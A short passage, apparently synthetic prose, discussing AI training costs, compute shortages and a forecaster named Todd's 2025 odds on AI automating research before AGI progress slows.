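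The financial limit may be further away than Todd expected. Todd's article used an estimate that the largest training runs would cost about $10 billion by 2028, but at the rental price used earlier, most of Anthropic's 2026 models cost no more than about $200 million each to train. A shortage of computing power would still slow the search for better methods.

In 2025, Todd gave roughly even odds that AI would take over enough of the research in time to avoid the slowdown. If it didn't, AGI would probably still arrive, but more slowly. If revenue kept rising in the meantime, AI would resemble driver assistance in the 2010s, a successful business whose original goal was still years away.
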